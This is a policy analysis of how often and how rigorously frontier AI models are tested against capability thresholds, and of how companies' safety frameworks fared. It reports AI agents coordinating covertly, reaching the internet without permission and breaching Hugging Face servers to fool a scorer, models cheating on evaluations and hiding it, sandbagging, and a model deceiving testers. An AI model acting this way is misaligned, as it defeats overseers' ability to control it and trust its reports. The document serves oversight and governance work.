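The same margin is less reliable when tests are scheduled by date. At ninefold annual growth, effective compute triples in six months and adds about eight points, which allows an alert threshold of 57%. At 76-fold annual growth, it rises almost ninefold in six months and adds about 16 points, so the alert threshold would have to drop to 49%. A regulator that set the threshold at 57% when growth was slow would have too small a margin if growth sped up, and would need to lower the threshold or test more often.

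The margin also has to cover the time needed to reach a conclusion and act on it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported OpenAI's first warning about Astra on 7 August, and the company confirmed the Critical level on 1 September, 25 days later. If development had continued at the fastest rate in the table, those 25 days would have added about two points in the example, and three months spent building safeguards would have added about eight. A developer can avoid needing the extra margin by holding the model back during that time. OpenAI partly did this when it slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

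Anthropic's original policy left little room for such delays. The company tested at every fourfold rise and aimed for a sixfold buffer below the threshold, so a model that had just passed one test could be within a factor of 1.5 of the threshold by the next. At ninefold annual growth, it would close that gap in about two months.

### How tests can miss a crossing

Scores don't always rise as smoothly as this arithmetic assumes, and a developer may not have built the tests that would show a jump. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically. The model places danger on a single scale and assumes that evaluators can order their tests by the level of danger each one detects. A "test sensitivity" describes how well the tests cover each part of the scale. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test has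 detected, so it can be too low but never too high.

If the sensitivity is a constant *k* above the threshold, the chance that testers are still unaware of the crossing when the AI system has moved *d* units past it is:

chance of a miss = e^(−*k* × *d*)

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a capability scale from 0 to 10 and a threshold at 5. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. The reported results correspond to sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. With the more sensitive tests, evaluators detect the crossing after an average of 0.5 units of progress. With the less sensitive tests, the average delay is 1.5 units, and there is a just under 10% chance that evaluators still haven't detected the crossing when the system reaches 10.

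The results get much worse if evaluators have not prepared for more dangerous systems. When the sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, the weaker tests miss the crossing about 40% of the time. One unit at a sensitivity of 0.5 and four units at 0.1 give a miss probability of e^(−0.9), or 0.41. The better tests miss it only about 10% of the time, because they are likely to detect it between levels 5 and 6. If policymakers set the threshold above level 6, where testing is poor, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

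Putting all the effort into tests of the threshold has a drawback too, because evaluators would see little of the trend leading up to it and might conclude that the danger was still far off. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers. They also find that the longer a developer waits to build good tests, the more it must spend in a short time to have even a moderate chance of detection.

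The model's most useful assumption about timing is that an unchanged test gives the same result each time, so repeating it on abilities it has already covered provides no new information. A law that doubled the number of test dates would achieve little if developers ran the same questions twice as often. Long intervals between tests still cause delay, however good the tests are. A developer that tests only once every two units of progress will discover what its tests could have shown about one unit late, on average.

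Legislators can't use the model to decide how many months to put in a law, because it measures delays in units of AI progress and its sensitivities are invented. Bova and colleagues say that real sensitivities are hard to infer from published evaluations. The model also puts all dangers on one scale, although an AI system can be excellent at cyberattack and poor at biology, and it leaves out false alarms, which a regulator would have to deal with constantly. It is more useful for comparing testing programmes than for predicting how any one of them will perform.

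Companies gain a lot by releasing first, which gives them a reason to keep evaluations short and predictable. In one simulation, developers invest in tests early on and then cut back under commercial pressure. The early investment keeps the tests' estimates accurate for a while, but they fail just past the threshold, after everyone has come to trust them. Bova and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to scale up in smaller steps when systems are approaching a threshold and developers are about to release stronger ones. This would give evaluators more time.

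### The model that OpenAI never meant to release

The events of 2026 are a strong argument against relying on a law that requires tests only before public release. Such a law would be simple, though, and it would cover the moment when misuse becomes possible for the most people.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May and June the company began reinforcement learning runs on several research models that it did not plan to release. It ran many agents (copies of a model that each use software tools to work on a task) and meant to keep them apart for much of this work. On 12 May one agent left a note on a shared server asking the others for a missing file. By 26 May an agent had accessed the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but when the server failed in early July, the people leading the response did not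 know that agents had been using it as a message board. They blocked a known flaw, rebuilt the server and restarted the cybersecurity evaluations.

The agents soon set up a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had impossible tasks, and they seem to have wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An OpenAI security alert led to an investigation on 19 July, eight days after the attack began and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

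The counts are approximate because METR's investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The dates come from OpenAI. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that mainly drove the incident as an internal prototype "not intended for release". This is the most important fact for a legislature, because a rule that required evaluations only before release would never have required anyone to test that model.

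Other schedules would have had a better chance of catching the problem in the 60 days between the first note and the attack, but none would have been certain to catch it.

| When the law requires a test | Would it have required one between 12 May and 11 July? |
|---|---|
| Before public release | No, as far as the main model is concerned |
| Every six months | About a one in three chance, if the dates fell at random |
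| Every three months | About a two in three chance |
| After a fourfold rise in effective compute | Perhaps not, since OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Before internal deployment | Only if the law treats training and evaluation with tools as deployment |
| After a security incident | Yes, because OpenAI opened one on 5 July |

The last row depends on people connecting the incident to the model. Engineers who think they are repairing a faulty server have no reason to ask for an alignment evaluation. A law could help by requiring developers to find out whether an agent caused a security incident before they restart the work, and to re-test the model if one did.

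OpenAI was running a demanding capability test at the time, so a shortage of tests was not the problem. It had switched off some of the protections that its customers' versions have, to see what the models could do. OpenAI later found that its usual production software and instructions could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had used hindsight to improve some of the monitors in its investigation.

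Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing. OpenAI has also described incidents in which its models reached the public internet during tests by outside evaluators, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A law that requires earlier tests should therefore also set conditions for how they are run. Isolation and monitoring matter most when evaluators remove a model's safeguards, which they need to do to measure its full ability.

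### Testing before internal deployment

Models meant for the public also spend time inside the company first. In August, according to Axios, OpenAI held back Astra until it had the right safeguards, but slowed the model's development instead of stopping it. If a law required evaluations only before release, a company that judged a model too dangerous to sell could use it for its own research without having to test it.

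AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. An internal model may have access to a company's code and computing clusters. If it also does research, it can help build its successor before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

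Developers create huge numbers of experimental versions, most of them harmless, so fully testing each one before any employee used it would be impractical. Somebody also has to run a model to test it. The definition of "internal deployment" therefore needs to leave room for closely controlled experiments. A law could let evaluators and a small research team run a model in a sandbox, and require a full evaluation before more staff can use the model or it gets wider access to credentials, the internet or the systems that train other models.

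The sandbox stage would still need a separate duty, because the Hugging Face agents were in sandboxes when the trouble began. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning during all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A statute could similarly require isolation and monitoring from the first run with tools, and a capability evaluation before wider use. The duty during training would be fairly light for each version, but it would cover the period in which the July agents learned to communicate.

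The prototype also shows the limit of OpenAI's rule that models at the Critical level need safeguards during development. Developers have to run a model to find out whether it is Critical, and running the prototype was what created the danger.

### The price of testing more often

Pauses can delay development, and monitoring can use substantial compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold in August. The paper puts the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Much of the overall burden came from fixing weak security in a hurry, so routine tests would be less of a burden for a company with good safeguards, though the monitoring overhead is more likely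 to recur.

Expert time is harder to get. METR's investigation took three people a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and used about $400,000 of free API credits, and it mostly covered one week of agent activity. Few people have the skills for such work. If several developers had to arrange outside evaluations every quarter, they would soon compete for the same evaluators.

Testing at every twofold rise would mean about three evaluations a year at ninefold annual growth and about six at 76-fold growth. If each took the 25 days that OpenAI needed to reach its conclusion about Astra, evaluation would fill about 80 days of the year in the first case and more than 150 in the second. Testers would have much less time to design harder tests, which matter more than repetition in Bova and colleagues' model.

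Hurried tests also tend to understate what a model can do, because elicitation takes time. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened its interval for re-testing improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. This was reasonable, but the longer interval required a larger margin, and models have improved faster since.

Developers can avoid part of this trade-off by running cheap tests often and expensive ones rarely. They can run automated questions and tasks on every major checkpoint, and delay an uplift trial with more than a hundred novices until the automated scores reach the alert threshold or the company wants to expand access. The cheap tests have to be sensitive enough for this to work, even if that means some false alarms.

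Continuous monitoring can replace some tests of how a model behaves, but not tests of what it knows. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) separates fixed evaluations, which measure known risks, from monitoring during training and internal use. Monitoring might reveal agents looking for ways out of a sandbox. It is unlikely to reveal that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, because normal training runs don't include such requests.

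How a deadline affects behaviour depends on who bears the consequences of missing it. When a test must come before release or wider internal use, a late result delays the company but doesn't put anyone else at greater risk. When a test is due every six months, the model stays in use while the evaluators finish, so the public bears the risk of a late result. A regulator can therefore be generous with extra time in the first case. In the second, it could grant an extension on condition that the developer doesn't give the model any new tools, users or training until the results are in.

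## What should an evaluation have to cover?

A developer can test on every date the law sets and still learn little, because a weak test gives a reassuring result. To prevent this, a rule can specify up to six parts of an evaluation: the dangers it covers, the version of the model, the effort spent on elicitation, the human comparison group, the tester's independence and access, and the record the developer must keep.

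Lawmakers can word each part more or less strictly. Of the wordings Schuett and colleagues consider, the loosest requires "adequate methods", a middle one requires the "state of the art", and the strictest specifies a protocol. "State of the art" is a weaker requirement than it seems. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, quote a European Commission definition that covers what is "accepted as good practice in technology" and need not include research at an experimental stage. Much of the best work on AI evaluation is still experimental, so a developer could comply by using methods its own researchers have abandoned.

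The table shows what a developer could do wrong while complying with each wording.

| Part | "Adequate methods" | "State of the art" | A named protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Skip one that it considers unlikely | Skip one that has no accepted test | Test the listed dangers and ignore a new one |
| Version tested | Test a chatbot, then sell it as an agent with tools | Leave the safeguards on, if rivals do, and count refusals as inability | Test the set-up described, then release the model with a tool that the protocol omits |
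| Elicitation | Give up after a few attempts | Use published techniques and hold back better ones of its own | Stop at the prescribed budget while scores are still rising |
| Human comparison | Recruit novices who have no reason to try hard | Copy a published trial that gave people too little time | Recruit the right number of people with the wrong skills |
| Independence and access | Hire a friendly consultant | Give outsiders the same shallow access that rivals give | Grant all the listed access, but only days before release |
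| Record | Keep only the final score | Publish a summary as vague as everyone else's | Complete the form and delete whatever it doesn't ask for |

Rules can most easily be strict about which version of the model is tested and what record is kept. A rule could require one test without safeguards, to measure what the model can do, and another with them, to measure what users can get it to do. Both tests should include the tools that users will have. It is much harder to prescribe elicitation, the methods testers use to draw out a model's capabilities.

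### How hard testers should try

AI agents often do better when testers let them work for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a paper by AISI researchers, found that larger compute budgets substantially improved results in cybersecurity, mathematics and other fields. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do* reports gains in success rates of up to 25%. Newer models benefit most, so a protocol that kept using a budget that was sensible in 2025 would underestimate the abilities of each new generation by more than the last.

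But very large budgets waste money. AISI mentions a measure that could help testers decide when to stop, the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt at a cyberattack costs $50 and one in fifty works, a success costs $2,500. Plenty of criminals could afford that, so an attack that works only 2% of the time can still be a threat. A regulator could tell testers to keep raising the budget until extra spending stops improving the results, or until a success costs more than a plausible attacker would pay.

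Testers must also decide whether to measure a model's average performance or its best. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that only the average requires large samples. With a few long attempts, a person can step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA. The best performance is usually more relevant to a dangerous capability, since an attacker would also help the agent past such obstacles.

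Comparisons with people need similar care. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (joelbkr) describes a benchmark on which people with doctorates scored about twice as high as the best AI agent but had four times as long. On another, each task would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars, while the agents spent a few dollars at most. METR (2026) points out that testers have to measure human and AI effort in the same units, such as dollars, to compare them fairly. In an uplift trial, a developer could hide how much a model helps by giving novices no practice with it, or by setting a deadline so short that novices fail with or without the model. A rule should therefore require developers to report how they recruited, trained and paid the participants, and how much time they gave them.

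### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

If a law named a test, every developer would face the same questions and a regulator could compare their scores. The history of SWE-bench Verified shows the risk of naming one. This benchmark contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and filtered out faulty ones. It became a standard measure of programming ability, which matters for thresholds on automated AI research.

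Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting the scores. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many hidden tests rejected correct answers, for instance because they required a function name that the description never mentioned. The models had also seen some of the answers in training. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems.

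These flaws distort scores in opposite directions. The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so an excellent programming model with no knowledge of the answers might score no more than about 84%. If a law had set a capability threshold at 85%, that model would have stayed below it, while a less able model that had seen the answers could have crossed it. In April 2026, in the Hacker News discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, a co-creator of the benchmark put the top score at 93.9% and called the test saturated. With scores that high, the benchmark could hardly distinguish one strong model from another.

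The hidden tests could also be too lenient. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of some of the projects reviewed fixes that the automated grader had passed, and would have rejected many of them.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in July, about five months later. By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

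Even when a benchmark is named, developers can still make different choices about how to run it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because some problems did not run reliably on their systems. Epoch AI thinks leaving out these problems makes very little difference. But when it upgraded its own testing software and raised its limits on model use, scores rose significantly.

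Companies want high scores on a programming benchmark like SWE-bench, but they would want low scores on a test that triggers legal duties. If the questions were public, a developer could train a model to fail them without removing the dangerous ability. Keeping the questions secret would make this harder, but it would also make errors harder for outsiders to find. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of SWE-bench's public replacement, found that 15% to 24% of the replacement's problems were unsolvable. Its author reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. If a regulator keeps its tests secret, it should pay independent experts to look for faults in them. It would be safer for the statute to name the dangerous ability and for the regulator to keep a list of accepted tests, each with an expiry date.

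### What test recognition does to a pass mark

Models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify records of both. Their results mean that, given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models did better than their predecessors.

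Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found only limited effects in models with downloadable weights. When those models remarked on being tested, their answers shifted by at most 3.7 percentage points on average, although one model's answers to political questions moved by 26 points. Aranguri and Bloom, by contrast, found that such remarks made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark.

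If the law tolerates harmful behaviour in only 1% of cases, a shift of 3.7 points could allow a model to pass even though it misbehaves 4% of the time in ordinary use, because it might do so just 0.3% of the time in the test. The same shift matters little if the pass mark is 50%. Lawmakers can't correct for this with a standard margin because the effect varies so much between models, but they could require developers to compare each model's test results with its behaviour in monitored use.

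How often a model mentions being tested is a poor measure of how often it recognises a test. Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found such mentions in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised as many but mentioned them less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that what models learn about evaluations in training can make them behave more safely even when they don't mention being tested.

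Most of this evidence concerns tests of how a model behaves. A capability threshold can fail if a model deliberately performs below its ability when tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes research in which models were less sensitive to capability tests than to safety tests, which is mildly reassuring.

### Why the full record matters

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as success. If a law had set its threshold at 40 hours, whether the model crossed it would have depended entirely on how cheating was scored. METR considered none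 of these figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in tests of hacking ability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate at between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs for the five models. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often left it out. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes results.

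This kind of review is impossible if a developer keeps only scores. The law should require developers to keep complete transcripts, the prompts, tools and budgets they used, and a list of the attempts they excluded. Developers should also report results twice, once with cheating counted as success and once with it counted as failure. Counting all cheating as failure could hide a danger, because a model that breaks into the testing software during a hacking test has shown that it can hack.

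### Who should run the tests

The case for letting developers test their own models depends on their advantage in elicitation, which Schuett and colleagues describe. A capable outsider with a week's access may miss an ability that the developer's staff would find.

A developer has an interest in a low result, which can spare it the cost of safeguards or a delayed launch. Without falsifying anything, its testers can stop while the score is still low, and nobody outside the company will know what another month of work would have found. Companies do sometimes publish results that cost them money, as OpenAI did when it reported that Astra had reached its Critical level, but a law also has to deal with companies that wouldn't.

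Developers can pass on some of what they know to outside evaluators. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without guardrails, access to its raw reasoning and a guide to setting up its programming tools. A law could require developers to provide this kind of help, then have an outside team try to beat the developer's score. If the outside team did much better, the regulator would have good evidence that the developer had not tried hard enough. If it did no better, the regulator would learn less, since both teams might have missed something.

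A tester can have access to a model without being independent of its developer. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

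Brundage and colleagues propose a more formal system, in which private auditors would check developers' safety claims and assess whole companies, including how they secure their models and use them internally. Auditors would see model internals, training processes and governance records, interview staff, and choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. Especially sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where only part of the audit team would see it. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or redacted version. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change.

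The proposal sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels". Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels and can rule out significant deception at the highest. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say the top two are not yet feasible. An audit that depends mostly on the company's own account could therefore satisfy a law that required only an "independent audit". Whether this will happen is a question for Illinois, which will require annual audits from 2028.

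Payment is another weakness, because an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose financial ties, standardise their contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers. They also want urgent work on other ways to pay for audits, and a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Some of the people behind it work for organisations that already evaluate models or might sell audits, so they have an interest in the market the proposal would create. But the safeguards would restrict those organisations too, which makes the proposal more credible.

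Government institutes don't depend on developers for fees, and they can test a model whose developer hires no auditor. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the British and American institutes (UK AISI and CAISI) jointly tested a Chinese model in July 2026, when it was about to become downloadable. But government institutes don't always get full access. AISI did not have the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 for its study of cheating. Government institutes can also have accidents. On 28 July, AISI discovered that agents in one of its own hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs.

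Developers should do most of the elicitation, and auditors with enough access should repeat some of the tests, without letting the developer choose which. A government institute could concentrate on the most dangerous capabilities and on disputed results, and occasionally repeat an auditor's work without warning. The institute would need a legal right of access to the unrestricted model, its reasoning and the developer's elicitation methods to do any of this before release.

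## What happened when companies applied thresholds of their own?

Since 2023, AI companies have been setting capability thresholds in safety frameworks, testing models against them and deciding how to respond to the results. These frameworks are the closest thing lawmakers have to a trial of threshold rules, but the trial is poorly controlled because each company wrote its own rule, ran most of the tests, judged the results and chose what to publish.

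### Claude Opus 4

In early 2025 Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its models until then had been at ASL-2, which meant that Anthropic trained them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and defended their weights against opportunistic theft. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to withstand sophisticated attackers other than states. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had to move up a level if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

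Claude Opus 4 became the first model at ASL-3 in May 2025. Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections, and its announcement gives no test scores. Anthropic called the move proactive, but by its own summary of the policy, this kind of uncertainty was enough to require ASL-3. The final decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy.

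To block extended help with weapons, Anthropic added classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. It also put more than 100 security controls in place. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, because stealing the model's weights would require copying very large files.

Nine months later, Anthropic explained why tests had not settled the question. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

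The threshold seems to have changed what Anthropic did. The company had concluded that its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not need ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company began preparing anyway because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold. Anthropic also credits the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers. A company has reasons to praise its own policy, but Anthropic also accepted safeguards that sometimes block legitimate users.

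### OpenAI's High rating in biology

OpenAI went through a similar process in the summer of 2025. In June, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing. In July it released ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as High. The company said this classification was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

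OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows in more detail how the company reaches such a decision. OpenAI gave Astra four tests of laboratory knowledge and compared each score with an "indicative threshold" based on how well experts do. Astra refused many questions, so OpenAI also calculated an upper estimate that counts refusals as correct answers.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
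|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (know-how that is rarely written down) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, so OpenAI treated it as High. Without the adjustment for refusals, it would have exceeded two. OpenAI may retire the tests of tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols, because models now score so well on them that they may no longer be informative. Of the two remaining tests, Astra exceeded the threshold on one and not the other. All four tests compare the model with experts, although the High threshold concerns help for novices. OpenAI says that laboratory studies with people could still change its conclusion.

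For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four other tests, three of them new, and Astra stayed below the threshold on each. The company admits that the thresholds for the new tests were hard to set. It set them using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also retired two older tests. In one, unfinished versions of the model had used a variable name in the software to infer how many correct answers each question had.

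OpenAI says it started replacing the old tests before it began testing Astra. The order matters because a company that chooses its tests after seeing the scores can decide the result. Outsiders' only evidence of the order is OpenAI's own statement.

### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability Critical on 1 September, after a first warning in August. This was the clearest use of a threshold in 2026. The evidence was stronger than in biology because testers could watch the model carry out an attack from start to finish.

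OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving it any technical ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual defences. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Within 12 hours it also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of the operating system.

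The other results were harder to interpret. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspects that the model had memorized some of the flaws during training. Astra also solved 86 of the 226 challenges from Irregular, an outside security company, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. One way to reach OpenAI's threshold is to break into "many hardened real-world critical systems". A company could therefore have used Irregular's finding as an excuse to wait, but OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation.

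OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating, because it judged the safeguards sufficient. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, at first to a small group of testers.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and was able to underperform in evaluations without getting caught when testers instructed it to. Under the company's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership decides and can do so without the group. A board committee, also internal, can reverse the decision.

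It is also unclear how much of the delay the threshold caused. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. But OpenAI had paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, which came to light before the August warning. It held back a larger run until 28 August while it dealt with both problems. Claude Opus 4 is better evidence that a threshold alone can change a company's behaviour, since no comparable incident had just occurred.

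### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI went further with Astra's successor. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, September 2026).

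OpenAI's most drastic decision, withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, was based on the model's behaviour and not on a capability threshold. The reported failings concern what the model tended to do, which capability tests do not measure. OpenAI had released the previous model, which it rated Critical for hacking, because it trusted that model's behaviour and safeguards. A law with only capability thresholds would have required safeguards for GPT-6.1 Astra if it was as capable as its predecessor, but deceiving its testers would not have triggered any duty.

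### How the thresholds moved

Anthropic has revised its policy most often and explained its reasons most fully. It lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. The threshold for helping people who have basic training make weapons has changed little, although it no longer mentions radiological or nuclear weapons. The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed much more.

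Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

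For automated AI research, Anthropic's recommendations for developers differ greatly from its own plans. In the July version of its policy, it recommends that developers at this threshold make a strong argument that even the best-equipped states could not use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans include ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, and risk reports that outsiders review. Meeting the threshold therefore gives Anthropic more to document and build, but does not automatically require it to stop.

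Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected, so its evidence was too weak to persuade others to act. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company could not meet the highest requirements alone, since RAND, a research organisation, considers its top standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but thought this would defeat the levels' purpose. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

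GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the original goals of such policies, and the rewrite puts the first at risk. That goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, because training without them would count as unsafe under the companies' own policies. The post's author helped METR develop the idea in 2023. Anthropic now sets itself public safety goals and grades its own progress, which puts less pressure on it than a ban on training would.

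An earlier revision, version 2.2, drew criticism for its timing. It took effect on 14 May 2025, shortly before Anthropic first used ASL-3, and narrowed that level's security standard to exclude some threats from insiders, according to Anthropic's version history. The criticism included *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post written around the release of Claude Opus 4. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but when a company relaxes a requirement just before it has to meet it, outsiders can't tell whether the company has learned something or is avoiding the effort.

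OpenAI also rewrote its framework as its models approached a threshold. Early in 2025 it found that its deep research system, without safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The new framework followed in April, about three months before the first High rating. OpenAI said it needed faster, more frequent evaluations, among other reasons. Stelling and colleagues point out that the 2023 version had a team looking for new categories of risk and the 2025 version does not. The new version also lets OpenAI consider rivals' practices when judging whether its own safeguards are adequate.

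Revisions can also make a policy stricter. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond its existing framework, with stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. The rule it applied to GPT-6.1 Astra a month later was closer to this new approach than to the published capability thresholds.

Google DeepMind's framework became broader and vaguer between versions 2.0 and 3.0, both from 2025. Version 3.0 adds harmful manipulation and covers misalignment in more detail. But where version 2.0 set a threshold at double the 2020–2024 pace of AI research, version 3.0 refers to progress "substantially accelerating" compared with historical rates. It also merges two cyber thresholds, which had included numerical benchmarks, into one, and allows the company to justify a deployment by comparing the added risk with the risk from competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found no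 clear justification for these changes.

xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. The company had released Grok 4 in July, and the model's results in cyber evaluations exceeded the thresholds in the draft. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds for that reason, but a binding rule would have made the company explain why it removed them.

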